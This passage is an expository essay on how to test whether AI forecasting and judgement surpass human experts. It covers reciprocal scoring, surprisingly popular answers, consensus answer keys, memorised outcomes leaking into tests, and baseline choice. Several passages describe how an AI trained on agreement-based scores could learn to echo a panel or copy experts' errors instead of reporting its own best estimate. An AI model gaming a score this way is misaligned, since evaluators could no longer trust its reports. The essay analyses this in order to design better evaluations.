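Conditional forecasts can also reveal what people disagree about. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate fell from nine times the superforecasters' to six times once both groups made the same assumption about when powerful AI would arrive, so most of their disagreement was about what such systems would do. However, only about twenty specialists answered,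 and the two surveys defined extinction slightly differently.

People often want to know what a policy would cause, but a pair of conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without it, can badly mislead them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. A government is more likely to impose one when a pandemic is severe, so a good forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if masks save lives.

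Suppose that a severe and a mild pandemic are equally likely, and that a mandate would cut deaths from 300,000 to 270,000 in the severe one and from 100,000 to 90,000 in the mild one. The government would impose the mandate in 80% of severe pandemics and 20% of mild ones. The correct conditional forecasts are then 234,000 deaths with a mandate and 140,000 without. Someone who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the mandate causes 94,000 deaths, when it would prevent 20,000 on average.

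Karger and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same, then comparing the answer with a baseline forecast. This is the right question for a policymaker, but the answer can't be fully checked because nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy.

AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten article reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts. The institute's staff still rank AI below top superforecasters on such questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. They also said that when a user tells an AI forecaster to assume rapid AI progress, it raises its estimates on all AI questions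 without really working out the implications. They expected results from a new benchmark within months.

An AI could approach causal questions by forecasting outcomes under many combinations of circumstances, then forecasting again with only the policy changed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

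The institute is building a test of causal forecasts using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play it out many times to measure the true effect of that decision. Even if an AI beat every human player's forecasts on this test, it would be unclear how far skill at predicting a game with written rules carries over to real economies and wars.

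### Reciprocal scoring

Under reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. The reasoning is that if the other group's members are able and honest, the best way to predict their median forecast is to work out the right answer.

Karger and colleagues set this out in a model. Write $\hat\theta$ for a forecaster's best estimate of the truth and $\hat m$ for what she expects the others to say. Suppose she gives weight $\alpha$ to being right and weight $\pi$ to the prize, and that both penalties grow with the square of her error. Her best forecast is

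$$f = \frac{\alpha\,\hat\theta + \pi\,\hat m}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

If she has no reason to think the others will differ from her, $\hat m$ equals $\hat\theta$ and she reports exactly what she believes.

Forecasters may agree on an answer that is easier to find than the truth. If they are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all say zero and collect the full reward, or all repeat the first figure they find online. Karger and colleagues argue that honest work becomes the only stable strategy if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the research and expects anyone else who does it to reach the same answer.

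The researchers tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, on topics such as oil prices and Covid cases. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 members of the public. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for accuracy, to compete at predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to enter a prize draw that ignored their answers. Median standardised errors, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The first two groups did about equally well (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal scoring group (p = 0.03).

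So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as an ordinary accuracy prize. But the questions all resolved within four weeks, and participants could look up much of the relevant information. That makes the result a weak basis for trusting the method on questions about 2100.

A second study shows that agreement isn't enough, because forecasters who agree can still make the same large error. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how many American lives thirteen Covid policies or combinations of policies would save. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total Covid deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The ranking could still be right, since a forecaster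 can misjudge the size of an epidemic and correctly judge which measures slow it.

Reciprocal scoring has a worse problem as a test of whether an AI is superhuman. Suppose an AI has good grounds for putting a risk at 10%, but every human panel puts it at 1%. The AI gets the best score by saying 1%. If a developer trains the system on that score, $\alpha$ is zero and the system learns to imitate the panel. Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters have a reason to ignore information others lack, and suggest large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help when an AI has noticed something nobody on the other team could find.

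The 2022 tournament used the method for questions about years after 2030. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, which could be a reason to trust those estimates. But the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, so some of their advantage may have come from familiarity.

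### The Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

A different approach gives credit to minority views. In 2004, Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Write $x_k$ for the share who actually choose answer $k$ and $y_k$ for the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Anyone who chose $k$ receives

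$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k},$$

plus a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately. An answer therefore earns more if it is more common than people expected. Prelec showed that under certain assumptions, including a large group with the same background knowledge, respondents do best by answering honestly if the others do too.

The same two questions that encourage honesty can also help identify the correct answer. The rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. For example, 100 economists might judge whether a minimum wage rise reduced teenage employment in one state. They all know from experience that 90% of them would say yes if it did, and that 60% would say yes even if it didn't, because older studies suggest that such rises reduce employment. They start out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely.

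In fact the rise had no effect, so 60 say yes and 40 say no.

| | Say yes | Say no |
|---|---|---|
| Number of economists | 60 | 40 |
| Probability they give to an effect | 60% | 20% |
| Share of "yes" answers they predict | 78% | 66% |
| Truth serum score for the answer | −0.20 | +0.42 |

On average, the economists predict that 73% will say yes. Only 60% do, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct although the majority rejected it. The correct answer is more popular than predicted whether or not the rise had an effect. Everyone is unsure which is true, so every prediction lies between 60% and 90%, while the actual share is 60% if the rise had no effect and 90% if it had one.

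Prelec and two colleagues reported in 2017 that the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting on questions with known answers, such as whether a given city is the capital of a US state. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg also expect to be outnumbered.

The economists' example works because they know how often their colleagues would be right in either case. People may not know this on contested questions. Suppose there really was an effect and 70% say yes, but the majority rarely meet dissenters, so the group predicts that 85% will. The rule then picks "no", which is wrong. It could also favour a small school of cranks who know they are in the minority, for the same reason.

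If an evaluator used surprisingly popular answers as an answer key and an AI agreed with them more often than the human majority did, that would be some evidence that the AI judged better than the majority. But the rule can only select from answers that people already give, so it can't select a correct answer that only the AI has thought of.

### Grading the reasons

Another substitute is to judge the argument instead of the conclusion. Karger and colleagues suggest having outside judges rate the creativity, logic and factual accuracy of forecasters' written reasons. In a comparison with AI, the judges shouldn't know who wrote each argument. Many readers recognise machine prose even with the names removed, so an editor should first put all the arguments into the same style and length.

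The evaluator should also check whether the judges' grades are a good guide to accuracy. One way is to have the judges grade arguments about questions that have already been resolved, but whose outcomes they don't know, and see whether the arguments with the best grades came with the best forecasts. If they didn't, high marks for an argument about the year 2100 may only show that it is well written.

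Grading the reasons given for an answer can sometimes identify a judge who is better than all the people involved, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. If an AI notices that a famous study of the minimum wage counted the same twelve towns twice, economists can confirm the error in an afternoon, even if all of them had missed it for years. Arguments about human extinction seldom rest on a point that anyone can verify so easily. They depend on analogies and on how much weight to give many uncertain steps, and a grader who shares the usual view may mark down a better one.

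### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A few researchers asked long-range questions long enough ago that the outcomes are now known. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chances that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances that borders would change.

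| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons (p < 0.001). They even beat a forecast that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time. Specialist knowledge made no significant difference on borders. Everyone's accuracy declined with time, declining 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

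Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a way to start a discussion, and list small samples, a crude measure of expertise and rushed answers among its faults. The nuclear result depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Its p-value is also too low, because it treats the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for each country as separate evidence. The result could easily have been different if events had gone another way. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, the specialists' lead grew, and when they assumed a nuclear war, it disappeared.

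The study shows that some people can forecast some slow developments decades ahead. It is little help with rare catastrophes, because participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% to zero. The 3% and 0.38% estimates of AI extinction would both have been rounded to zero.

No AI system has a comparable record, and developers replace their models long before a 25-year forecast could resolve. Old published predictions are a poor substitute for a planned study, partly because they are often vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1977 prediction about the average fuel efficiency of American cars, which can't be scored without deciding whether it covers new cars or every car on the road. Astral Codex Ten describes a better experiment, in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events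 from an AI and ask it to forecast them. Until someone does this convincingly, claims of superhuman long-range forecasting have to rest on short-range results.

### The part that turns on values

Some questions would remain contested even if everyone knew all the outcomes. To separate the factual part, an evaluator can ask what each person would conclude under different facts. Suppose a higher minimum wage would give a million workers an extra $1,500 a year each, or $1.5 billion in total. It would also eliminate 10,000 jobs that pay $25,000, a loss of $250 million. Leaving aside employers and prices, someone who considers a dollar lost through unemployment $w$ times as important as a dollar of extra pay should support the rise if

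$$1{,}500 > 250\,w, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 6 .$$

If the rise would eliminate 30,000 jobs, the limit falls to 2. A person whose $w$ is 4 should then change sides, so for that person the dispute is factual. People whose $w$ is 1 or 8 have no reason to change sides, and they disagree with each other about values. An evaluator can test an AI's estimate of job losses by the methods above, but must treat $w$ separately.

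People can also agree about priorities while disagreeing about facts. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked specialists and superforecasters how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, despite their very different estimates of the danger.

An AI could be superhuman at choosing $w$ only if some choices are better than others, and many philosophers think some are. Most people today believe that the opponents of slavery judged it better than the slaveholders did, and if moral judgement has improved, it could improve beyond that of anyone now alive. This could be true even if no moral facts exist independently of people. Perhaps a good moral judgement is simply one that a person would still accept with full information, no inconsistencies and no personal stake. An AI might come closer to meeting those conditions than people do.

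Some of these qualities can be tested. People often choose differently when a medical programme is described as saving 200 of 600 patients than when the same programme is described as letting 400 of them die. An AI that gave the same answer both times would be more consistent than they are. But a perfectly consistent egoist would pass too, so such tests are better at exposing bad judgement than at establishing good judgement.

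Other philosophers deny that there is a common measure. Joseph Raz argued that sometimes neither of two valuable things is better than the other, and yet they are not equally good. Someone may be unable to rank a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist, even after the lawyer's salary rises slightly. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made law the better one. If liberty and equality are like this, two people can weigh them differently without either making a mistake, and no score could show that an AI had weighed them better than both. One reply is that people can easily make some comparisons without a common scale, such as judging a mild insult to be less bad than torture.

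Evaluators can make a limited claim without settling this dispute. They can ask the people concerned which values of $w$ they consider reasonable, then check whether one policy is better at every one of those values. If everyone's $w$ is between 1 and 5 and the rise eliminates 10,000 jobs, supporting the rise is the better answer by everyone's standards, and an AI that recommends it has judged better than a person who opposes it. If one person insists on 8, the AI's answer is better only by the others' standards.

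## When the expert consensus may be wrong

When no outcome settles a question, evaluators often use the experts' majority view as the answer key. An AI then gets a point whenever it agrees with the majority, and gets no credit for being right where the majority is wrong.

Suppose a panel of experts answers 100 yes-or-no questions and its consensus is right on 80 of them. An AI is right on 90, and its errors are independent of the panel's.

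| | Consensus right | Consensus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

Suppose the expert consensus is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an AI that is right on more than 80 agrees with the consensus on 74. Those 74 include any questions that both get wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. A mimic that repeats the consensus agrees with it on all 100 but is right on only 80. A test that measures agreement with the consensus therefore ranks the mimic above the more accurate AI. Even an AI that made no mistakes would agree with the consensus on only 80.

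More generally, if the consensus is right with probability $c$ and the AI with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$ca + (1-c)(1-a) = (1-c) + (2c-1)\,a .$$

When $c$ is 0.8, an extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 percentage points of agreement, so the test would still rank AIs with independent errors in the right order. When the experts do little better than a coin toss, $c$ is close to 0.5 and agreement is almost useless for measuring accuracy.

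If an AI learned from the experts' writing, its errors are unlikely to be independent of theirs. An AI that is right on 90% of questions and an expert consensus that is right on 80% could agree on anywhere from 70% to 90% of them. They agree on 70% if they never make the same mistake, and on 90% if the experts share all of the AI's mistakes. When the AI is scored by its agreement with the consensus, copying the experts' errors therefore raises its score.

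### Fifteen language models and a panel of economists

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 language models 885 statements from the Clark Center's surveys of leading economists and counted how often each model chose the economists' most common answer on a five-point scale. Match rates ranged from 45% for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 65% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash.

The economists gave the most common answer only 52% of the time, even though their own votes helped decide what it was. Thirteen of the 15 models gave it more often. The result shows only that these models' answers were more conventional, but a developer could announce that they had outperformed the typical elite economist.

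Match rates fell on questions that divided the economists, and Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models fail on contested questions. Some of the fall is unavoidable, because when a panel is split almost evenly, as it was over the $9 minimum wage, one or two people can decide the most common answer. An excellent economist would often choose a different one. The models also almost never chose "strongly agree", which made up 13% of the economists' responses, so some of their answers counted as mismatches only because they were milder.

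Gürdal and Torul also report that the most confident economists were less accurate than moderately confident ones, where "accurate" means voting with the majority. This shows only that the most confident economists held minority views more often, and some of those views may have been correct. They acknowledge that their measure conflates agreement with correctness.

An AI's match rate with a panel of economists shows whether it would give a minister roughly the advice that mainstream economists would. This is useful to someone who wants a cheap summary of professional opinion. But the match rate can't show that the AI has better judgement than the panel, because copying the panel's answers would earn the highest possible score.

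### Condorcet's jury theorem

There is a mathematical argument for trusting majorities. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered an odd number of voters, $n$, who each have a probability $p$ of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k} .$$

When voters judge independently and each is right with probability $p$, adding more voters moves the probability that the majority is right towards 1 if $p$ is above one half, and towards 0 if $p$ is below it. If 101 voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 2% of the time.

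The theorem assumes that experts' errors are independent. Suppose that on 80% of questions the published evidence supports the right answer, and each expert who reads it has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each expert has only a 30% chance of being right. Overall, each expert is right 62% of the time.

| Number of experts | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if experts share the evidence |
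|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

When experts share the same evidence, adding more of them can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because a large majority is wrong whenever that evidence is misleading. The size of the majority doesn't help identify these cases, because about 70% of the experts back the winning answer whether it is right or wrong.

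Experts can also agree on a wrong answer because they share training, for example if they all learned the same false premise from one textbook. Shared incentives can have the same effect. If journals and funders favour the established view, some experts who doubt it will keep quiet, and others will choose a safer subject.

Asking many AI models doesn't make for a better jury. Gürdal and Torul found that two models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two economists. This is partly because the models used fewer points on the scale, but their votes were also more strongly correlated (0.65 compared with 0.37). Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company.

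### Stomach ulcers and airborne COVID-19

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, which they often attributed to stress. Most thought bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. An American study in 1954 seemed to confirm this by finding no bacteria in more than a thousand biopsies, but the researcher had used a stain that shows stomach bacteria poorly. Every specialist who relied on that study made the same error.

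In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, then examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. They published the results in *The Lancet* in 1984. Critics could still reply that ulcers let the bacteria in, so Marshall drank a culture of them and developed stomach inflammation, though not an ulcer. A trial that he and his colleagues published in 1988 provided stronger evidence. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria, but in only 21% of those who no longer had them. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health conference recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

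The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads moved faster. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that the disease "is NOT airborne". It held that the virus spread mainly by touch and in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. Most of the prominent dissenters were aerosol scientists and engineers, who study how particles move through air, but infection-control specialists had more influence on the official advice.

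The dissenters pointed to outbreaks such as one at a choir rehearsal in Washington State, where one ill singer appears to have infected as many as 52 of the other 60 people. They also traced the source of an error in medical teaching, that only particles smaller than five microns stay in the air. The figure came from research on which particles reach deep into the lungs. Much larger particles can drift across a room.

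In July 2020 the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. The WHO soon accepted that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it didn't plainly call the virus airborne until December 2021, about 21 months after tweeting that it was not.

An AI that blamed bacteria for ulcers in 1985, or recommended opening windows to reduce the spread of COVID-19 in April 2020, would have lost points on a test scored against the expert consensus of the time. The second result would also have depended on which profession supplied the panel, since aerosol scientists might have marked the answer correct.

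### Panels that underestimated AI progress

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They did so in the 2022 tournament on existential risk and again in a late 2025 survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert in the survey predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is imprecise, but it was still more than double the forecast for 2026.

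Todd (2026) gives further examples in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 an AI appeared to solve one, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

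Not every panel was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions by 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and many expected rapid progress.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
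| Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This group was roughly right about several benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an earlier analysis, found no overall bias across the pooled questions. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications. Superforecasters weren't always the most sceptical group. They expected AI to win on ForecastBench sooner than the experts or the public did.

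Some forecasting experts reply that these misses shouldn't count separately because AI capabilities are correlated. As Astral Codex Ten explains their view, the misses may be "one big correlated failure". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a general acceleration in AI, which would produce record scores on ten benchmarks that wouldn't otherwise occur. She therefore gives each record a 10% chance, and all ten together the same 10% chance. If all ten happen, a critic who treats them as independent will wrongly conclude that she gave the whole set a chance of one in ten billion.

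This is a good reason not to count ten benchmarks as ten failures. It applies less to later surveys, because people who answered in late 2025 could have learned from the surprises of 2022 to 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the recent acceleration would last, so he often chose forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was reasonable at the time, though he says he also underrated the chance of further acceleration. Another explanation in the Astral Codex Ten article is that the usual method of starting from past rates works badly for AI. The record so far has too few even partly independent surprises to show which explanation is right.

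AI forecasters have made the same mistake. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at only 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten. So an AI's agreement with superforecasters about AI progress is weak evidence that either is right.

### The case for deferring to experts

Warren, Marshall and Morawska are well known partly because they turned out to be right. Most people who reject an expert consensus are wrong, and many of them have good credentials. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued from 1987 that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. South Africa's president took such claims seriously, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that the country's delay in providing HIV drugs led to more than 330,000 deaths.

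When an AI and a consensus disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is the AI are

$$\frac{a\,(1-c)}{(1-a)\,c} .$$

In the opening example, with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, the AI is right in 69% of disagreements. If the consensus is right 95% of the time, which may be realistic for textbook science, the same AI is right in only 32% of disagreements. When the AI disagrees with the consensus, it is more likely to be right than wrong only if it is more accurate than the consensus.

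Before an evaluator knows how accurate a new AI is, the AI's disagreement with the expert consensus is evidence against it. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a good system, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. If the consensus is right 80% of the time, the good system disagrees with it on 26% of questions and the poor one on 44%. One disagreement therefore lowers the probability that the AI is the good system from 50% to 37%, and the AI has a 43% chance of being right on that question.

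Pooled forecasts also have a fairly good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. This supports deferring to a crowd by default, but provides little evidence about specialists' views on causes.

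### How an AI could earn credit for disagreeing

The evaluator can start by recording every disagreement between the AI and the expert panel before anyone knows the answer. Each entry should include the date, both probabilities, and the result that would settle the question. The log has to be complete because a developer who publishes only the disagreements in which the AI was right can make a mediocre system look good at spotting experts' mistakes.

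Only questions on which the AI and the panel disagree can show which is better. If the AI is right in 69% of disagreements, an evaluator needs about 50 resolved disagreements for an 80% chance of showing that this isn't luck. If the AI and the panel disagree on 26% of questions, that takes about 200 questions.

Many disputes won't be resolved so neatly, but the AI can still predict what new studies will find. In 1985, someone who accepted Marshall's theory that bacteria caused ulcers could have predicted that ulcers would return less often after the bacteria were eradicated, while someone who thought the bacteria were harmless would have expected little difference. The 1988 trial distinguished between the two theories years before most doctors changed their minds.

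The evaluator can also ask the AI to predict how expert opinion will change. A panel that has used all its evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction in which its own estimate will move. If it expects its estimate to rise from 30% to 50%, it should raise it now. An AI that repeatedly predicts these changes correctly is therefore using information the panel has missed. Reciprocal scoring, by contrast, rewards predictions of what a panel thinks at the time. But opinion can also change because of fashion or because older experts retire, so a correct prediction about a new study is better evidence. The evaluator should keep the predictions sealed so that they don't influence the experts.

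A quicker method is to give the AI an old dispute and only the evidence that was available then. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting companies already rerun their systems on past events using snapshots of old data. A snapshot limits what the system reads during the test, but the underlying language model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to forget doesn't remove that knowledge.

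Even partial leakage can greatly inflate a score. An AI that can work out the right side in 60% of past disputes will score 76% if it has memorized the outcomes of 40% of them. Comparing a model's results before and after its training data ends can help reveal leakage. Gürdal and Torul did this for two models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale just after that date (p = 0.028), which suggests that it had relied partly on memorized outcomes. Claude 3 Haiku's error didn't rise detectably, but it could still have relied on them.

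The safest approach is to train a model only on documents from before the dispute was settled. Researchers would have to exclude later editions and misdated web pages. The smaller supply of old text might also produce a weaker model, so its failure would be little evidence about the judgement of a current one.

The choice of disputes can also give away the answers. If the test contains only famous reversals of expert consensus, such as those on ulcers and airborne disease, an AI that always sides with the dissenters will get full marks. The evaluator should include disputes in which the dissenters were wrong, such as Duesberg's over whether HIV causes AIDS, in roughly the proportion in which they occur. The descriptions of the disputes shouldn't use terms that became common only after one side had won.

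### How a system trained on people can surpass them

Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that an AI trained to imitate people could know better than they do, and defines four grades of superhuman performance.

| Grade | The AI's squared error is no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the individual people's squared errors |
| Medium | The squared error of the people's average answer |
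| Strong | The squared error of the person who is best overall |
| Super-strong | The squared error of whichever person is closest on each question |

The weak grade means beating a typical specialist, and the medium grade means beating a panel. Nobody can consult the super-strong baseline in practice, because they would have to know in advance who will be closest on each question.

Cunningham describes five ways a model could give better answers by imitating people. One is that predicting the typical answer removes individual slips, much as averaging a panel's answers does. It doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, so a model trained on the medical literature of 1975 would have confidently given acid as the cause of ulcers.

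Another is specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so a model learns to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. This fails on subjects where the least knowledgeable people write the most. Cunningham gives astrology and partisan politics as examples, and many contested questions have the same problem.

A model can also combine facts that no single person knows all of, which Cunningham calls interpolation. Suppose one economist has found that employment falls by 2% in towns that raise the minimum wage, and another has found that it rises by 3% in towns that cut payroll taxes. Both know employment doesn't change in towns that do neither. If the effects simply add up, a model that has read both findings can predict a 1% rise in towns that do both, although neither economist could. The clues about ulcers were scattered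 in a similar way. Pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, doctors had long treated stomach complaints with bismuth, which happens to act against those bacteria, and a Greek doctor had been giving ulcer patients antibiotics since 1958.

Fourth, a model may have better priors, or assumptions about which patterns are likely. For example, it might find a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham points out that its answer could then depend on how the question is worded. The model might answer as an astronomer would if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but use the cycle it found if asked to complete a record of observations of Venus. Gürdal and Torul told their models to answer as "an expert academic economist", which encourages them to imitate economists. An evaluator looking for superhuman judgement should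 ask the model to predict the data a new study will report.

The last is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't explain. For example, they can often recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries by a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he notes the human writers may have had different goals. Telling the Future is more doubtful about this route, arguing that language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. The two views are compatible if text and ratings reflect only some tacit knowledge.

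Cunningham thinks removing noise and combining expertise could easily produce the first three grades, but the super-strong grade would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. When he last revised the essay, in April 2024, he had found no clear case of a language model answering a question that no person could. Newer successes in mathematics don't show whether imitation alone is enough, because developers now also train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check.

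If an AI were right where the expert consensus was wrong, a test with human-written labels would not detect it. When people label a photograph "no dog" and an AI correctly spots a dog in the shadows, the AI loses a point. Cunningham says that when an AI appears to beat people on such a test, it has either answered more consistently than they did or beaten amateurs on labels written by experts.

He suggests photographing known objects, or blurring old photographs whose contents are clear, so that the evaluator knows the answer without relying on anyone's judgement of the test image. For disputed economic or medical questions, evaluators could similarly ask the experts and the AI to predict the results of a finished but unpublished study that neither has seen.

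## Matching the baseline to the purpose and stating the result

The right human baseline for testing an AI depends on how someone will use the result. A donor choosing a charity, a company announcing a breakthrough and an official worried about misuse can each need a different baseline for the same system.

### Choosing a baseline for the purpose

Someone deciding whether to follow an AI's advice should compare it with the best advice they could otherwise get for the same money and by the same deadline. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI's forecast of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and estimates that a human team would have charged tens of thousands of dollars. Someone considering a $100 donation to a project to end colds won't hire the team, so their realistic alternative is their own guess. The AI is worth using if it beats that guess, even if every superforecaster would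 do better. A government about to spend a billion dollars on the project can afford the team, so it needs to know how the AI compares with the team.

Many people will use an AI alongside a specialist rather than in place of one. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should put more effort into testing teams of people and AI. They cite one study in which such teams appraised research evidence more accurately than either people or AI alone, and another in which adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination and trust. They also cite evidence that a more accurate AI can make a team worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong. A ministry that intends to keep its economists should therefore compare economists who have the AI with economists who don't.

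A claim that AI exceeds human ability needs a much harder test, against the best effort people can organise. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing and interpreting experiments, comes close to that standard. Its organisers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is hard to beat, because if an AI and two equally good experts each make one attempt, the AI's will be the best only one time in three. An AI that falls short of it may still be better than any one of the experts.

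A safety warning can rightly use a lower bar. If the danger is that an AI could help an amateur do what used to require a specialist, the AI only has to match an ordinary specialist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that many chemical and biological threats are of this kind. It also expects developers to find the AI's highest score informative as well as its average, since a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. The burden of proof also changes, because an official may want precautions until a test has ruled out that the AI is as good as a specialist, whereas an advertiser has to show that it is. But the people in the test still need enough time, tools and motivation, because if they underperform, the AI will look more dangerous than it is.

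Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a very different baseline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human mental abilities. They would give AI systems and people the same tasks in ten areas, including memory, reasoning and social understanding. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They chose this sample to capture the range of human ability while including the knowledge that people normally gain by adulthood and through schooling. For each area, they would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperformed.

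A representative sample of 1,000 adults, tested in ten areas, suits a claim about breadth. An AI that beats 99% of chess players but only 5% of people at understanding social situations isn't general, and reporting a separate percentile for each area would show that. The same sample would be a poor baseline for judgement on the minimum wage. It would include few or no labour economists, so an AI could outperform 990 of the 1,000 adults without outperforming anyone a minister would consult. Burnell and colleagues caution that even reaching the 99th percentile in all ten areas wouldn't establish that an AI had matched the full range of human ability, because no practical sample includes that full range.

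### How large a lead has to be

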